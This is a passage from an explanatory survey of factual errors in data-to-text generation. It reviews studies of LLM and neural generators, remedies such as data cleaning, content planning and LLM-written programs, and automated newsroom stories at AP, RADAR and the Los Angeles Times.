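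Song and colleagues also compared GPT-5.1's scores with those of the people who marked 240 of the texts. Within each source, the correlation between the systems' average scores from GPT-5.1 and from people ranged from 0.73 to 0.94, but even a high correlation is weak evidence with only four systems. However, the people also found fewer errors in the distilled student's texts than in the large model's on three of the five sources, and about twice as many on weather (1.67 per text against 0.78).

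A model can also avoid errors by saying less. After training on WebNLG, Qwen3-32B's hockey reports shrank from 75 tokens to 40. A sample report from the distilled student gives the teams, the season, the starting time and the final score, and nothing else. Song and colleagues therefore had both judges estimate how much of the important content each text covered. GPT-5.1 gave these estimates:

| Qwen3-1.7B | Wikidata | Hockey | Phones | Weather | Health |
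|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 91% | 74% | 60% | 46% | 50% |
| Distilled | 93% | 77% | 75% | 40% | 49% |

On the first three sources, the student made fewer errors and covered either slightly or much more. On weather it covered less, which may explain part of the improvement there. In another experiment, they trained the teacher on E2E's restaurant descriptions instead of WebNLG. It then made no errors on hockey, but its coverage score fell from 3.99 to 2.56 out of 5, so error counts need to be checked against coverage.

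### Short lists of facts

WebNLG has at most seven facts per text, which makes it one of the easiest tests of whether a model sticks to its data. In 2024, language models didn't clearly beat older systems on it. Huidrom, Belz and Lorandi (2024), in *Differences in Semantic Errors Made by Different Types of Data-to-text Systems*, had 15 annotators mark errors in 30 texts from each of 15 systems. These are the averages per system:

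| Type of system | Omissions | Additions | Repetitions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based (3 systems) | 13.0 | 17.3 | 1.7 | 32 |
| Neural, trained for the task (10) | 21.3 | 19.6 | 2.1 | 43 |
| Large language models, prompt only (2) | 18.5 | 29.0 | 0.5 | 48 |

The two language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, stood out for adding information that was not in the data. The most accurate single system was a trained neural system, which made 25 errors.

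These totals leave out an important kind of error, in which the text expresses the right fact with the wrong value, such as a wrong birthplace. Huidrom and colleagues counted an omission only if no words in the text were meant to express part of the input, and an addition only if the words didn't correspond to anything in the input. The totals also count a missing fact up to three times, once each for its subject, relation and object. Only one person marked each text.

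Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with much newer models in *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*. They prompted four language models with three worked examples and compared them with two models trained for the task, including T5-large, a long-standing baseline. Two LLM judges checked each text for unsupported facts, wrong names or values, and wrong relations. The table gives the share of WebNLG texts with at least one of these errors.

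| Model | Judge: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Judge: GLM 5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| T5-large, trained | 17.5% | 12.1% |
| T5Gemma 2, trained | 23.2% | 16.4% |
| Granite 4.2 | 9.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.2% | 3.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 8.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 4 | 4.5% | 2.4% |

Errors also increased with the number of facts, and they increased much faster for the trained models. According to the DeepSeek judge, T5-large's share of faulty texts rose from 8% with one or two facts to 26% with four or more. Yet T5-large had the highest BLEU score of the six.

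The judges probably make the language models look better than they are. One researcher checked texts from T5-large and Nemotron 3 Ultra for the same 110 records, and a second reviewed the disputed cases. They found 14 faulty texts from T5-large and nine from Nemotron, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

T5-large and Nemotron made different kinds of errors. Only T5-large contradicted the data or garbled names, and it left out facts in 11 texts, while Nemotron did so in one. In all nine of its faulty texts, Nemotron added plausible information that the data did not support. DeepSeek flagged only one of the nine, and GLM flagged none.

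Current language models now rarely contradict or omit facts when they write from short lists, but they still add to them. Nine texts in 110 is about 8%, though with a sample this small, the true rate could be from about 4% to 15%. Some additions that the judges caught in the full dataset were slight, such as writing that a player "plays for" a team when the data only list it as his club. A reader might not mind that, but it counts as an error in a strict comparison with the data.

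### Facts that conflict with what the model has learned

In theory, a model could also get a fact wrong because the data disagree with what it learned in pretraining. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, tested this with facts about Czech and Slovak subjects. They wrote three kinds of record:

- **Factual** records contain true facts, taken from questions about local Wikipedia articles.
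- **Counterfactual** records swap in other real names, dates or places of the same type, so that the Battle of White Mountain, fought in 1620, takes place in 2013.
- **Fictional** records use invented names and places.

Each record had one to nine facts. Nine open models each described every record in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers in Germany. That produced 102,492 texts, too many for people to check, so another language model, Kimi K3, scored each for faithfulness from 1 to 5. Omissions and writing in the wrong language also lowered the score.

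The two largest models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5 122B, averaged 4.96 and 4.90 out of 5. Any imperfect text loses at least one point, so at most 4% and 10% of their texts, respectively, scored below 5. The smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, averaged 3.49. Language affected the scores of small models far more than those of large ones. In Upper Sorbian, the three smallest models averaged 1.43, while the two largest averaged 4.85.

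Conflict with learned facts made very little difference to the scores. Across all models, texts generated from counterfactual records scored 0.05 points lower than those from the matching factual records, and texts from fictional records scored 0.03 lower. For the two largest models, the scores were 4.94 for factual records and 4.92 for the other two kinds.

The models may not have known these local facts, in which case the records didn't contradict anything they knew. When asked to sort the records into the three kinds, the two largest models were right only 52% and 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. But they still averaged 4.92 on the records they classified as counterfactual.

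In one clear case, Llama 4 Scout changed the date of the battle from 2013 back to 1620, despite an instruction in the prompt to keep every value exactly. A stronger instruction to treat the data as authoritative barely changed the average score.

#### A weaker judge would have found a larger effect

Kochelka and colleagues first used DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge. They scored 540 texts by hand and adjusted the judge's instructions until its scores came closer to theirs. On those texts, 81% of DeepSeek's scores were within one point of the human score, which looks acceptable. They then scored another 108 texts that they had not used for the adjustment. The table compares the two judges. Agreement is given as weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more than small ones.

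| | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people, first 540 texts | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Agreement with people, 108 new texts | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Points lost on counterfactual records | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Hallucinations in large models' texts, record classified as factual | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| Hallucinations in large models' texts, record classified as counterfactual | 0.7% | 10.7% |

(In the last two rows, the generating model did the classification itself.) Both judges read the same texts. If the researchers had used only DeepSeek as a judge, they could have concluded that large models hallucinate three times as often when they take the data to be false, but Kimi's judgments show almost no difference.

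It is unclear why DeepSeek marked the counterfactual texts down so much. When the researchers told it which records were counterfactual, it raised those texts' scores by 0.25 points on average, but its scores overall agreed less with people's.

Kimi is also biased towards higher scores than people give, a tendency that Sedoc, Mille and colleagues (2025) found among LLM judges in a competition on English and Spanish texts. Its scores exceeded human scores by 0.35 points for factual records but only 0.16 for counterfactual ones. This 0.19-point difference is about four times the effect measured with Kimi, so the true effect could be zero or slightly in the opposite direction.

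Claude Opus 5 agreed with people best of all, but using it for every text would have cost too much.

### Long tables of numbers

Language models still contradict their data most often when the data are long numerical records. Even the sample forecast that Song and colleagues print, written by their distilled student model, does this. It predicts 17.19°C and heavy rain for 7 January, but the record's four readings for that day are between 10.37°C and 16.6°C, all with overcast skies and no rain. The forecast also gives one temperature per day, as if it stayed constant.

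Input length is probably not the only cause of errors. In the basketball experiment with three input formats, the longest format led to the fewest errors. In QUINTD-1, the weather and health records are the longest and also require the most comparison and summary, so the test can't separate the two causes. Researchers could separate them by padding a short record with irrelevant values, or by adding the daily highs and lows to a weather record so that the model only has to copy them.

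Better models make far fewer of these errors. In weather texts, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 5.06 contradictions of the data per text, Qwen3-32B 1.70 and GPT-4.1 0.34. None of the three had special training.

The leading models of late 2026 may well do better still, but nobody appears to have published a comparable test of them on long numerical records. The 2026 studies by Priyanka and Kochelka and their colleagues used at most nine facts per text. Both turned off or minimized the models' step-by-step reasoning, which would probably help most with sums and comparisons. Today's best models would therefore likely make errors in fewer forecasts than GPT-4.1, which made them in 49%, but how many fewer is unknown.

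## Experiments that try to reduce invented facts

Every remedy for hallucination assumes a cause, so testing the remedy also tests the explanation. When researchers removed unsupported material from the training texts, generators produced fewer invented facts, as expected from the training loss, but they still made errors in reporting the data in their tables. More cautious generators made fewer errors partly because their texts contained less information. A conventional computer program written by a language model had the best result in a human check, with no hallucinations in 100 short texts.

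### Cleaning the training data

The people who wrote E2E's restaurant descriptions often left out part of the record or added something that wasn't in it. Dušek and colleagues corrected the records to match the descriptions. If a description didn't mention the price, for example, their script deleted the price from the record. They then trained the same neural generator on the original pairs and on the corrected ones.

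On the original test records, slot errors fell by 97%, from 4.27% of slots to 0.12%. Nearly all of that was omissions, which fell from 4.11% to 0.02%. Additions barely changed (0.14% to 0.10%), but there were only about six of them to begin with. The corrected test records show the separate effects better:

| Training data | Missing slots | Added slots | All slot errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.59% | 0.40% | 4.05% |
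| Only omissions corrected | 1.40% | 0.37% | 1.86% |
| Only additions corrected | 3.23% | 0.05% | 3.29% |
| Both corrected | 0.72% | 0.07% | 0.87% |

Correcting the additions mainly reduced additions, and correcting the omissions mainly reduced omissions, as we would expect if the generator reproduces the errors in its references. On the original test records, however, correcting only the omissions also reduced additions. Dušek and colleagues suggest that the corrected records may have been harder, more useful examples.

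This remedy makes the generator include more of the data. In 100 texts that people checked, omissions fell from 22 to none, and slight language faults fell from 14 to five. The cleaning helped even though the script made mistakes in 39 of the 200 records that the researchers inspected.

Osuji and colleagues see a need for remedies that work on every kind of data, but this one does not work for basketball. Adding a winning streak to a box score requires looking up the earlier games. So for *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding*, Hongmin Wang cut the reports instead. A program kept a run of sentences about one player or team only if at least one number in it matched the box score. Wang also added values such as half-time scores to the tables, so that more of the reports' claims had a source.

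The average report shrank from 334 words to 206. The cuts targeted recent form, fixtures and decisive moments, which a fan can't get from the table.

Wang then retrained three existing generators on the shortened reports. The table shows the effect on two of them, measured by the relation generation check, which extracts facts from a text and looks them up in the box score.

| Generator | Training reports | Facts extracted per report | Facts that match the box score |
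|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 generator | original | 23.7 | 74.8% |
| 2017 generator | shortened | 23.4 | 79.9% |
| Generator with a content plan | original | 34.3 | 87.5% |
| Generator with a content plan | shortened | 33.5 | 91.5% |

Judging by BLEU's penalty for short texts, the planning generator's reports shrank from about 96% to about 61% of the length of the human reports. Yet they contained almost as many box-score facts as before, and the number of wrong ones fell from about 4.3 to 2.9 per report. Most of what the generator left out therefore had no source in the table. The third generator had a worse side effect, which was that its reports became almost identical. They nearly always followed the score with a claim that one team "were the superior shooters".

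Wang also read 30 reports that the planning generator wrote after training on the cleaned and enlarged dataset. About 3% of the sentences had no basis in the table, but 12% misstated something that was in it. Cleaning therefore seems to remove most unsupported statements but leave many misreadings of the table. The human-written reports for the same games had about five unsupported passages each.

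Wang tried to reduce the misreadings by also training the network to match each number in a report to the correct cell of an emptied table. The share of sentences with wrong claims fell from 12% to 9%. In one report, the new version correctly gave Joel Embiid the 22 points that the old one had credited to Jahlil Okafor, but it included less about how the game unfolded.

### Learning from only part of a sentence

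Most reference sentences in WikiBio contain information that is not in the fact box, so discarding every faulty pair would remove most of the data. Rebuffel and colleagues cite an experiment in which a network trained on only the cleanest 20% of pairs produced texts that were more precise but covered less. Two groups therefore tried to separate the supported words in a sentence from the rest.

Tian and colleagues wanted to test their conjecture that a generator hallucinates when it continues a fluent phrase without consulting the record. They gave each word a confidence score:

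$C_t = A_t + (1 - A_t)\,P_B(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$

The attention score $A_t$ measures how much the record contributes to the choice of word. If $a$ is the vector that summarises the record and $h$ the one that summarises the text so far, then

$A_t = \dfrac{\|a\|}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|a\| + \|h\| + \|a+h\|\right)}$

This is 0 if the record contributes nothing and 1 if the preceding text contributes nothing. $P_B$ is the word's probability according to a second, simpler language model, which sees the preceding words but gives little weight to those that came from the record. It therefore learns stock phrases and not facts about particular people. These invented values for the biography of Frank Lino show how the two parts combine:

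| Word | $A_t$ | $P_B$ | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lino" (from the record) | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| "born" (a stock word) | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| "attorney" (neither) | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.31 |

During training, the program keeps each reference word with probability $C_t^{\rho}/(C_t^{\rho}+\gamma)$ and trains the generator only on the words it keeps. It also learns $\rho$ and $\gamma$ during training. On WikiBio, $\rho$ settled at about 3.4, which makes the odds of keeping "born" about 40 times the odds of keeping "attorney". When the generator writes a text, the program also shifts the probabilities towards words with high confidence. An optional cut-off removes any word whose confidence is too low.

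People then rated 500 texts from each version. They called a text faithful if the table or the reference supported everything in it.

| Generator | Faithful | Average words | Table cells covered | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 79.6% | 19.1 | 39.4% | 93.6% |
| First network, with confidence | 86.8% | 17.0 | 37.8% | 94.6% |
| Second network | 75.6% | 20.1 | 38.4% | 95.2% |
| Second network, with confidence and a strict cut-off | 84.8% | 18.7 | 38.7% | 89.6% |
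| The same, with a reward for length | 80.8% | 21.4 | 40.2% | 85.4% |

The first network gained some of its accuracy by including less information. Where it had described Frank Lino as "an American criminal defense attorney", the new version gave his birth details and ended with "is an American." The bottom row is a better test of whether brevity explains the whole improvement, because those texts were longer than the second network's original ones and covered more of the input table. More of them were faithful even so, but the gain shrank from nine points to five, and more of the sentences read badly.

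The experiment only partly supports the conjecture about attention. When Tian and colleagues replaced the confidence score with the network's ordinary probability for each word, precision on the PARENT score was 78.8%, compared with 79.5% for the full method and 77.6% without the method. So about 60% of the improvement did not depend on measuring attention to the record. Perhaps ignoring improbable words in the references helps by itself.

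Rebuffel and colleagues label the words before training starts:

1. Each noun, adjective or number scores 1 if it appears in the table. Otherwise its score depends on how often it accompanies the same table entries elsewhere in the dataset, so "cyclist" can score well next to "discipline: track".
2. A parser splits the sentence into statements, and the program averages the scores within each statement.
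3. Words that score below 0.4 count as unsupported.

In 300 sentences labelled by people, about 81% of the words this procedure flagged were unsupported, but it found only 60% of all the unsupported words.

The generator then has three branches, for content, hallucination and fluency, and adds up their outputs with adjustable weights. In training, the weights are 0.5, 0 and 0.5 for a supported word, and 0, 0.5 and 0.5 for an unsupported one. The network still learns that biographies often open with a date of birth, but mostly in a branch whose weight the user can lower later. Rebuffel and colleagues used weights of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 to generate the test sentences.

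| Source of the sentences | Unsupported words (automatic) | Average words | Fully factual (human rating) | Table cells covered (human count) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | 23.8% | 19.2 | 32.0% | 4.47 |
| Rival network with the highest BLEU | 10.1% | 16.8 | 55.0% | 4.45 |
| Standard network | 4.2% | 13.8 | – | – |
| Three-branch network | 1.4% | 14.6 | 76.6% | 4.46 |
| Standard network, unsupported words deleted from training texts | 0.7% | 12.0 | 86.1% | 4.07 |

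Deleting the unsupported words produced the most factual sentences, but also the shortest and plainest. The full biography it produced for the art historian Wayne Dynes was "wayne r. dynes is a professor." The three-branch network covered as much of the table as the references did, so its advantage over the network it was compared with did not come from omitting facts.

The automatic percentages are too low because they come from the labelling procedure used in training, which misses two-fifths of unsupported words. By that measure, the three-branch network wrote one unsupported word in every five sentences, but people found almost a quarter of its sentences not fully factual.

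The weights also let us test whether the network had learned to separate the two kinds of content. Raising the hallucination weight from 0.1 to 0.2, while lowering the content weight, reduced PARENT precision from 79% to 73%, and raising it to 0.3 reduced precision to 54%. Some of that drop reflects broken text, because the hallucination branch never learned to write whole sentences.

Deleting words harms fluency more when the references are worse. On ToTTo's original, uncorrected sentences, people rated only 8.8% of the deletion method's texts as fully fluent, compared with 50.0% for the three-branch network. Many of the deletion method's texts had no subject. The two methods were similarly factual, at 50.0% and 55.9%. All these percentages are multiples of 1/34, so the raters probably saw only 34 texts per system.

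### Planning what to say

If a generator makes mistakes because it has to search hundreds of records for each word, it should do better with a short list. Puduppully, Dong and Lapata tested this in *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning*. Their generator first chooses a sequence of records, the content plan $z$, and then writes the text from it:

$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, z)$

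For the Herons' game, the plan might begin with the two teams and their final points, then Ruiz's 31. The training data didn't include plans, so the researchers extracted them from the human-written reports by matching names and numbers to the box score.

The planner raised the share of extracted facts that match the box score from 75% to 87%, and the number of such facts per report from 24 to 34. Crowd workers also counted the facts in individual sentences:

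| Source | Supported facts per sentence | Contradicted facts per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 generator | 3.19 | 1.09 |
| Generator with a content plan | 4.90 | 0.90 |
| Human sportswriters | 2.98 | 0.28 |
| Templates | 6.98 | 0.21 |

The planning generator's text contained more facts than the older generator's, and a smaller share of them were wrong (16%, down from 25%). However, the workers' counts are noisy. The templates copy their numbers from the input table, so most of the contradictions in the bottom row are probably the workers' mistakes.

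In another experiment, Puduppully and colleagues supplied a plan extracted from the human-written report, so the generator no longer had to choose the facts. The share of correct facts rose only from 87.5% to 89.2%. Most of the remaining errors therefore arise when the generator turns the plan into sentences, and a better planner won't remove them.

The benefit almost disappeared when people who knew basketball checked whole stories. Thomson and Reiter's annotators found 18 to 22 errors per story from this generator, similar to the number from the others they tested. The extraction check had found only about four wrong facts per report, but it ignores wrong words and invented fixtures.

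A plan doesn't prevent such inventions either. One report by the planning generator ends with Boston playing "host to the 76ers on Friday", although the table contains no schedule. The generator was trained on complete reports, which often end by mentioning the next game. A later planning generator, in *Neural Data-to-Text Generation with Dynamic Content Planning* (2020), scored better on RotoWire but still got facts wrong. The paper attributes these errors to missing background in the input, such as earlier results and future games.

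### Programs written by language models

A language model can also write a program in advance, which then generates the daily texts. Like distillation, this uses the large model once and needs much less computation afterwards. Two papers, from 2024 and 2025, tested this approach on WebNLG's short lists of facts.

In 2024, Warczyński, Lango and Dušek described the first version in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*. They showed Llama 3 70B one training pair at a time and asked for Python code that would turn the facts into the human-written text. A script ran the code and accepted it if the output was within about five characters of the human-written text. Otherwise the model tried again. This produced 3,408 rules, and the model wrote about 110,000 more from examples it had made up.

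The following year, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, did without reference texts, which also removes the unsupported facts that references bring with them. Several copies of a language model, each with its own instructions, build the program in a loop:

1. One invents test inputs that cover every type of fact.
2. One designs the program, and another codes it function by function.
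3. The program runs on the test inputs, and a language model judges whether each text expresses all the facts and nothing else.
4. Another studies the failures and orders either repairs to particular functions or a new design.

The loop ends when every test passes or after a fixed number of rounds. The result was 16 programs, one for each subject area, with an average of 168 lines each. Experts in text generation checked samples from both projects:

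| Source of the texts | Minor hallucination | Major hallucination | Omission | Poor language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2024 paper, 75 texts each** | | | | |
| Rules written by Llama 3 | 4% | 13% | 8% | 13% |
| Llama 3, prompted directly | 8% | 7% | 7% | 19% |
| BART, trained on WebNLG | 20% | 33% | 19% | 16% |
| **2025 paper, 100 texts each** | | | | |
| Program written by GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 6% | 19% |
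| Llama 3.3, prompted directly | 7% | 5% | 6% | 22% |
| BART, trained on WebNLG | 22% | 40% | 25% | 20% |

A minor hallucination is something like a misspelled name, and a major one is an unsupported fact. The 2025 program omitted facts no more often than the prompted model, so it did not avoid hallucinations by saying less. No hallucinations were found in 100 texts, but the true rate could still be about 3%. An LLM judge reported additions in 2.9% of the program's texts across the whole test set.

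The 2025 comparison also gives the program an advantage, because GPT-4.1 wrote it and a weaker model wrote the direct texts. When Llama 3.3 did both jobs, its program did slightly worse than direct prompting. The judge, which was also Llama 3.3 and may have been biased towards its own prose, found additions in 4.9% of the program's texts and 4.4% of the direct ones, and omissions in 12.6% of the program's texts and 8.0% of the direct ones. The program's good result may therefore be due more to the stronger model than to the use of code.

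Code has a clearer advantage when the data contradict common knowledge, because a program contains no learned facts. On records with swapped names, the judge found additions in 20.9% of the texts that Llama 3.3 wrote directly and in 7.0% of those its program produced. On records about invented people and places, however, the program did worse, with additions in 6.5% of its texts, compared with 1.8% of those Llama 3.3 wrote directly.

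The 2025 version of the program generated the texts for the entire WebNLG test set in seven seconds on an ordinary processor, while Llama 3.3 took 6,360 seconds on a graphics processor. But the programs did worse on unfamiliar data. On the standard test set, the judge accepted the grammar of 73% of the texts from GPT-4.1's program and 75% of the texts generated directly. On the swapped records, the figures were 52% and 82%.

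A wrong rule is easier to find than a wrong probability in a network, because a programmer can trace a word to the line of code that produced it. In the 2024 project, a programmer took an average of three minutes to correct each of five hallucinations. However, a faulty rule causes the same error every time it applies. If a rule reports the half-time score as the final score, every game report will be wrong until someone corrects that line, but an editor who reads just one will see the problem, and the correction fixes them all. If a neural generator gets the score wrong in one report out of 50, it will produce 20 wrong reports in 1,000, and correcting one leaves the other 19 wrong.

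Rules that seldom apply are the most dangerous because their faults are easy to miss. If a faulty rule affects one game in 50, an editor who reads ten reports has only an 18% chance of seeing the error. Unfamiliar input can also expose faults that earlier tests missed. Some of the 2025 programs ran without errors on WebNLG but failed on other test sets with different date formats.

### Generating, checking and revising

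The loop in the 2025 project checks a program before anyone uses it, but a system can also check each text before releasing it. The simplest way is to generate several candidates and keep the best. The generator in the E2E experiment chooses with a classifier that estimates how many slots are wrong in each candidate. Dušek and colleagues also tried choosing with their pattern script.

| Slot errors on the original test records | Original training data | Corrected training data |
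|---|---|---|
| No check | 15.94% | 0.97% |
| Classifier chooses | 4.27% | 0.12% |
| Pattern script chooses | 1.80% | 0.03% |

A better check left fewer errors, although the result in the last row looks slightly better than it should because the same script did both the checking and the scoring. But clean data without a check led to fewer errors than the original data with either check. A check can only choose among the candidates, so it can't help when every candidate has an error, as must often have happened with the original data.

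Revising the text avoids that limit but can introduce errors. In a story with ten errors, a check as good as the best automatic one in the 2021 competition, with 69% recall and 76% precision, would flag about nine statements, seven of them wrong and two of them right. If the system repairs all seven errors, three remain, or five if it also "corrects" the two true statements. Deleting everything flagged would also leave three errors, but it would remove two true facts. A second round may add little if the check misses the same errors again.

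Language models sometimes make unnecessary corrections. In *Integration of LLM Quality Assurance into an NLG System*, Chen, Heininger and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 correct the grammar and spelling of basketball reports from a commercial rule-based system. They used ten reports in each of three languages and linked each suggestion to the rule that produced the sentence, so that one correction could improve all later reports. GPT-4 also judged the revised text, and rated it a real improvement in 62% of cases in Spanish, 59% in French and 31% in German. Most of the model's hallucinations were changes to correct text or inaccurate corrections, so Chen and colleagues let a person accept or reject each suggestion. They did not test corrections of facts.

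The main obstacle to correcting facts with a check-and-revise loop is that the check may not detect the errors current models make. In the 2026 comparison by Priyanka and colleagues, two LLM judges missed almost all the Nemotron 3 Ultra texts in which people had found unsupported additions. A loop that relied on either judge would have left those texts unchanged, however many times it ran.

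## What newsrooms that automate stories have reported

Newsrooms were publishing software-written stories years before they had large language models, mostly using templates, which copy values from the data instead of picking likely words. The best-documented service, at the Associated Press (AP), a US news agency, produces thousands of company reports a quarter. AP editors say these contain fewer errors than the reports journalists used to write, but neither the AP nor RADAR, a similar British service, appears to have published an error rate. The widely reported failures came from wrong data or missing rules. Much less is public about newsrooms that use language models to write stories from data.

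### Earnings stories at the Associated Press

The AP began automating its stories on companies' quarterly results in July 2014. Nieman Reports' *Automation in the Newsroom* describes how the system worked about a year later:

1. Analysts at Zacks Investment Research, a financial data company, collect figures from regulatory filings, share prices and press releases, and send them out as a data feed.
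2. Wordsmith, a program from the company Automated Insights, compares the figures. It works out whether the company made a profit, whether it did better than a year earlier, and whether it beat analysts' forecasts.
3. Rules with fixed thresholds determine the wording and the structure. A reporter has a feel for when a result is far from the forecast, but the program needs an exact range. The same rules decide whether a missed forecast belongs in the headline.
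4. The program assembles the story from approved phrases and sends it to the AP's customers, many of them local newspapers.

In the first quarter, AP editors read every draft before release. By 2015 most stories went out without an editor reading them. Staff still added their own reporting on 80 companies and reviewed the stories about another 220. The AP also kept the stories simple. Other Wordsmith customers had the program name the main factors behind a result, but the AP left such analysis out to protect accuracy.

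AP editors spend about two hours a month maintaining the rules by recording changes such as stock splits and new headquarters, according to *Automated Content Production*, a chapter from a 2019 book by the journalism researcher Nicholas Diakopoulos.

The AP produced about 300 earnings stories a quarter by hand. With automation, it produced 3,000 a quarter by January 2015 and 3,500 later that year. Lindén, Tuulonen and colleagues (2019) give a figure of 4,400 in *News Automation*.

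The AP's claims about accuracy are less precise. Philana Patterson, the editor in charge, told White in *Automated earnings stories multiply*, an article on the AP's own site, that testing had revealed "a fair number of errors", that mistakes had since become rare, and that almost all the remaining ones came from wrongly entered numbers. She also said the AP made far fewer errors than when reporters wrote the stories. But when Nieman Reports asked for the error rates before and after automation, she declined to give them.

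She said the AP had traced only two published errors to the algorithm. The AP's quarterly totals suggest it had released roughly 12,000 automated stories by then, which would mean about one error per 6,000 stories. However, this rate includes only errors that somebody noticed and that the AP blamed on the software. It leaves out errors in the data, which the AP said were the main kind, so we can't use it to estimate how often readers received a false story.

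### RADAR's local stories

RADAR (Reporters And Data And Robots) is a joint venture between the Press Association, a British news agency, and the start-up Urbs Media. It turns national datasets into local stories, such as one on how many people died on Shropshire's roads in 2017. CJR's *Boosting local news with data journalism and automation* (2019) reported that RADAR produced about 8,000 stories a month with five data reporters and two editors.

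A RADAR reporter finds a government dataset with figures for each area, works out a possible story, gathers national background and writes a template with if-then-else rules. Each reporter writes about two templates a week, and each template yields about 200 local versions. Together the reporters produce 2,000 stories a week, which matches the monthly total of 8,000, so a month's stories come from only about 40 templates. *AI-powered journalism* reports 50,000 stories in three months, about twice that rate, but RADAR's output may have varied.

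Diakopoulos (2019), in *Artificial intelligence-enhanced journalism offers a glimpse of the future*, describes three checks. One journalist reads a sample of the stories, another traces the claims back to the original data, and an editor reviews the template's logic. RADAR keeps a copy of each source dataset so that staff can trace the claims. The sample is about one story in ten, according to *Automated Content Production*.

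Checking the template's logic can catch faults that are easy to miss in a sample of stories because the rules involved seldom apply. For example, an editor who reads the rules can notice that nobody planned for a count of zero.

RADAR's customers can check the stories themselves, but they often change little. In an audit of stories from October 2018, print publications reworked about half and online publications about one in five. The publisher JPI Media ran 95% of the stories as supplied, apart from new headlines and minor edits. So for many readers, RADAR's own checks were the last. CJR and Diakopoulos describe these checks in detail but do not report how many errors RADAR caught or missed.

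### Publishing with and without an editor

*Automated Content Production*, Nieman Reports and Lindén and colleagues describe a range of other arrangements:

| Organisation | Data | Steps before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters and Bloomberg | companies' earnings releases | software sends headlines straight to traders' screens |
| Klackspark, a Swedish football site | results from local leagues | software publishes 100-word reports and alerts reporters to unusual games |
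| Norwegian News Agency | football matches | software writes no story if a match is exceptional |
| *Los Angeles Times* | US government earthquake alerts, magnitude 3.0 and above | a reporter reviews the draft (as of 2015) |
| Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency | official websites and purchased data | a journalist proofreads |
| ProPublica, a US non-profit newsroom | a government database of 52,000 schools | editors review drafts and developers correct the program |

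Traders want headlines within a fraction of a second, so there is no time for an editor to check them. Reuters instead runs two or three systems in parallel, sometimes with a person as a further backup.

The Norwegian agency's rule is an unusual safeguard because the software writes no story when a match falls outside what its designers planned for. The agency went through 70 or 80 versions of its football software before launch and still chose not to cover such matches. The rule can work only if the data show that something unusual happened. If part of the stadium collapses but the data contain only the score, the software will write an ordinary match report.

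Template systems also make many errors before publication. Most of the first drafts ProPublica received had errors, usually a value in the wrong part of the story. Its editors marked up drafts, and developers changed the code so that the same mistake would not recur. One of ProPublica's editors warned that editing one of the 52,000 texts was not the same as editing them all, since a change that suits one school may not suit another.

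### Three failures and their causes

| Publisher and date | What readers saw | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| AP, July 2015 | Netflix missed forecasts and its shares fell 71% | figures from before and after a stock split |
| *Los Angeles Times*, June 2017 | a magnitude 6.8 earthquake near Santa Barbara | a government alert that gave a 1925 earthquake the wrong year |
| *Columbus Dispatch*, August 2023 | placeholders instead of the teams' mascots | missing values and no rule for handling them |

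In July 2015 Netflix split its stock, turning each old share into seven new ones. The AP then reported that the company's profit of 6 cents a share was far below the 32 cents analysts expected. Splinter's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?* explains that the 32-cent forecast was almost certainly for old shares. That is about 4 cents per new share, so Netflix had done better than expected.

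The AP also reported that the shares had fallen 71% since January, a sentence quoted in Business Insider's *Humans*. They had more than doubled in value. The false figure came from ignoring a stock split. If a share doubles in value and then splits into seven, each new share is worth 2/7 of the original price, which looks like a fall of 71%.

Nieman Reports attributes the error to data that did not reflect the stock split, as did Patterson, while *Automated Content Production* attributes it to an algorithm that did not account for splits. Both explanations can be true, since either correct data or a rule that stopped any story with such an unlikely fall would have prevented the error. Wordsmith had no such check in 2015. By 2019 the AP had checks for wild anomalies, such as a 90% drop, but it is unclear whether they would have caught a 71% drop.

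The AP corrected its story, but other outlets, including CNBC and the *Los Angeles Times*, had already run it. Most of them updated their copies, though Nieman Reports found that uncorrected versions remained online.

On 21 June 2017 the US Geological Survey (USGS) sent out an alert for an earthquake that had happened in Santa Barbara in 1925. USGS's *Errata for Latest Earthquakes* explains that someone had updated the earthquake's location in the records. The alert software misread the date, changed the year to 2025 and notified subscribers.

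One of those subscribers was Quakebot, the *Los Angeles Times* program that writes earthquake stories. The newspaper deleted an automated tweet about the earthquake and explained on Twitter that Quakebot relies on USGS alerts and that this one was wrong. TheWrap's *Fake California Earthquake Alert Sends Twitter Into a Tizzy* (2017) reproduces the messages. According to CBS News' *USGS Embarrassed By Fake Quake Report*, the newspaper also had to retract the story, and the alerts carry a warning that no seismologist has reviewed them. The date in the alert was eight years in the future, so a simple rule against future dates would probably have stopped the story.

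Quakebot had made a similar error before, when seismic waves from Japan led the USGS system to report an earthquake in California that never happened. The USGS says that stricter standards would reduce such false alarms but would also hold back alerts about real earthquakes. Quakebot also once missed a noticeable earthquake far out in the Pacific because its own rules covered only a fixed area of the map. The newspaper then enlarged that area.

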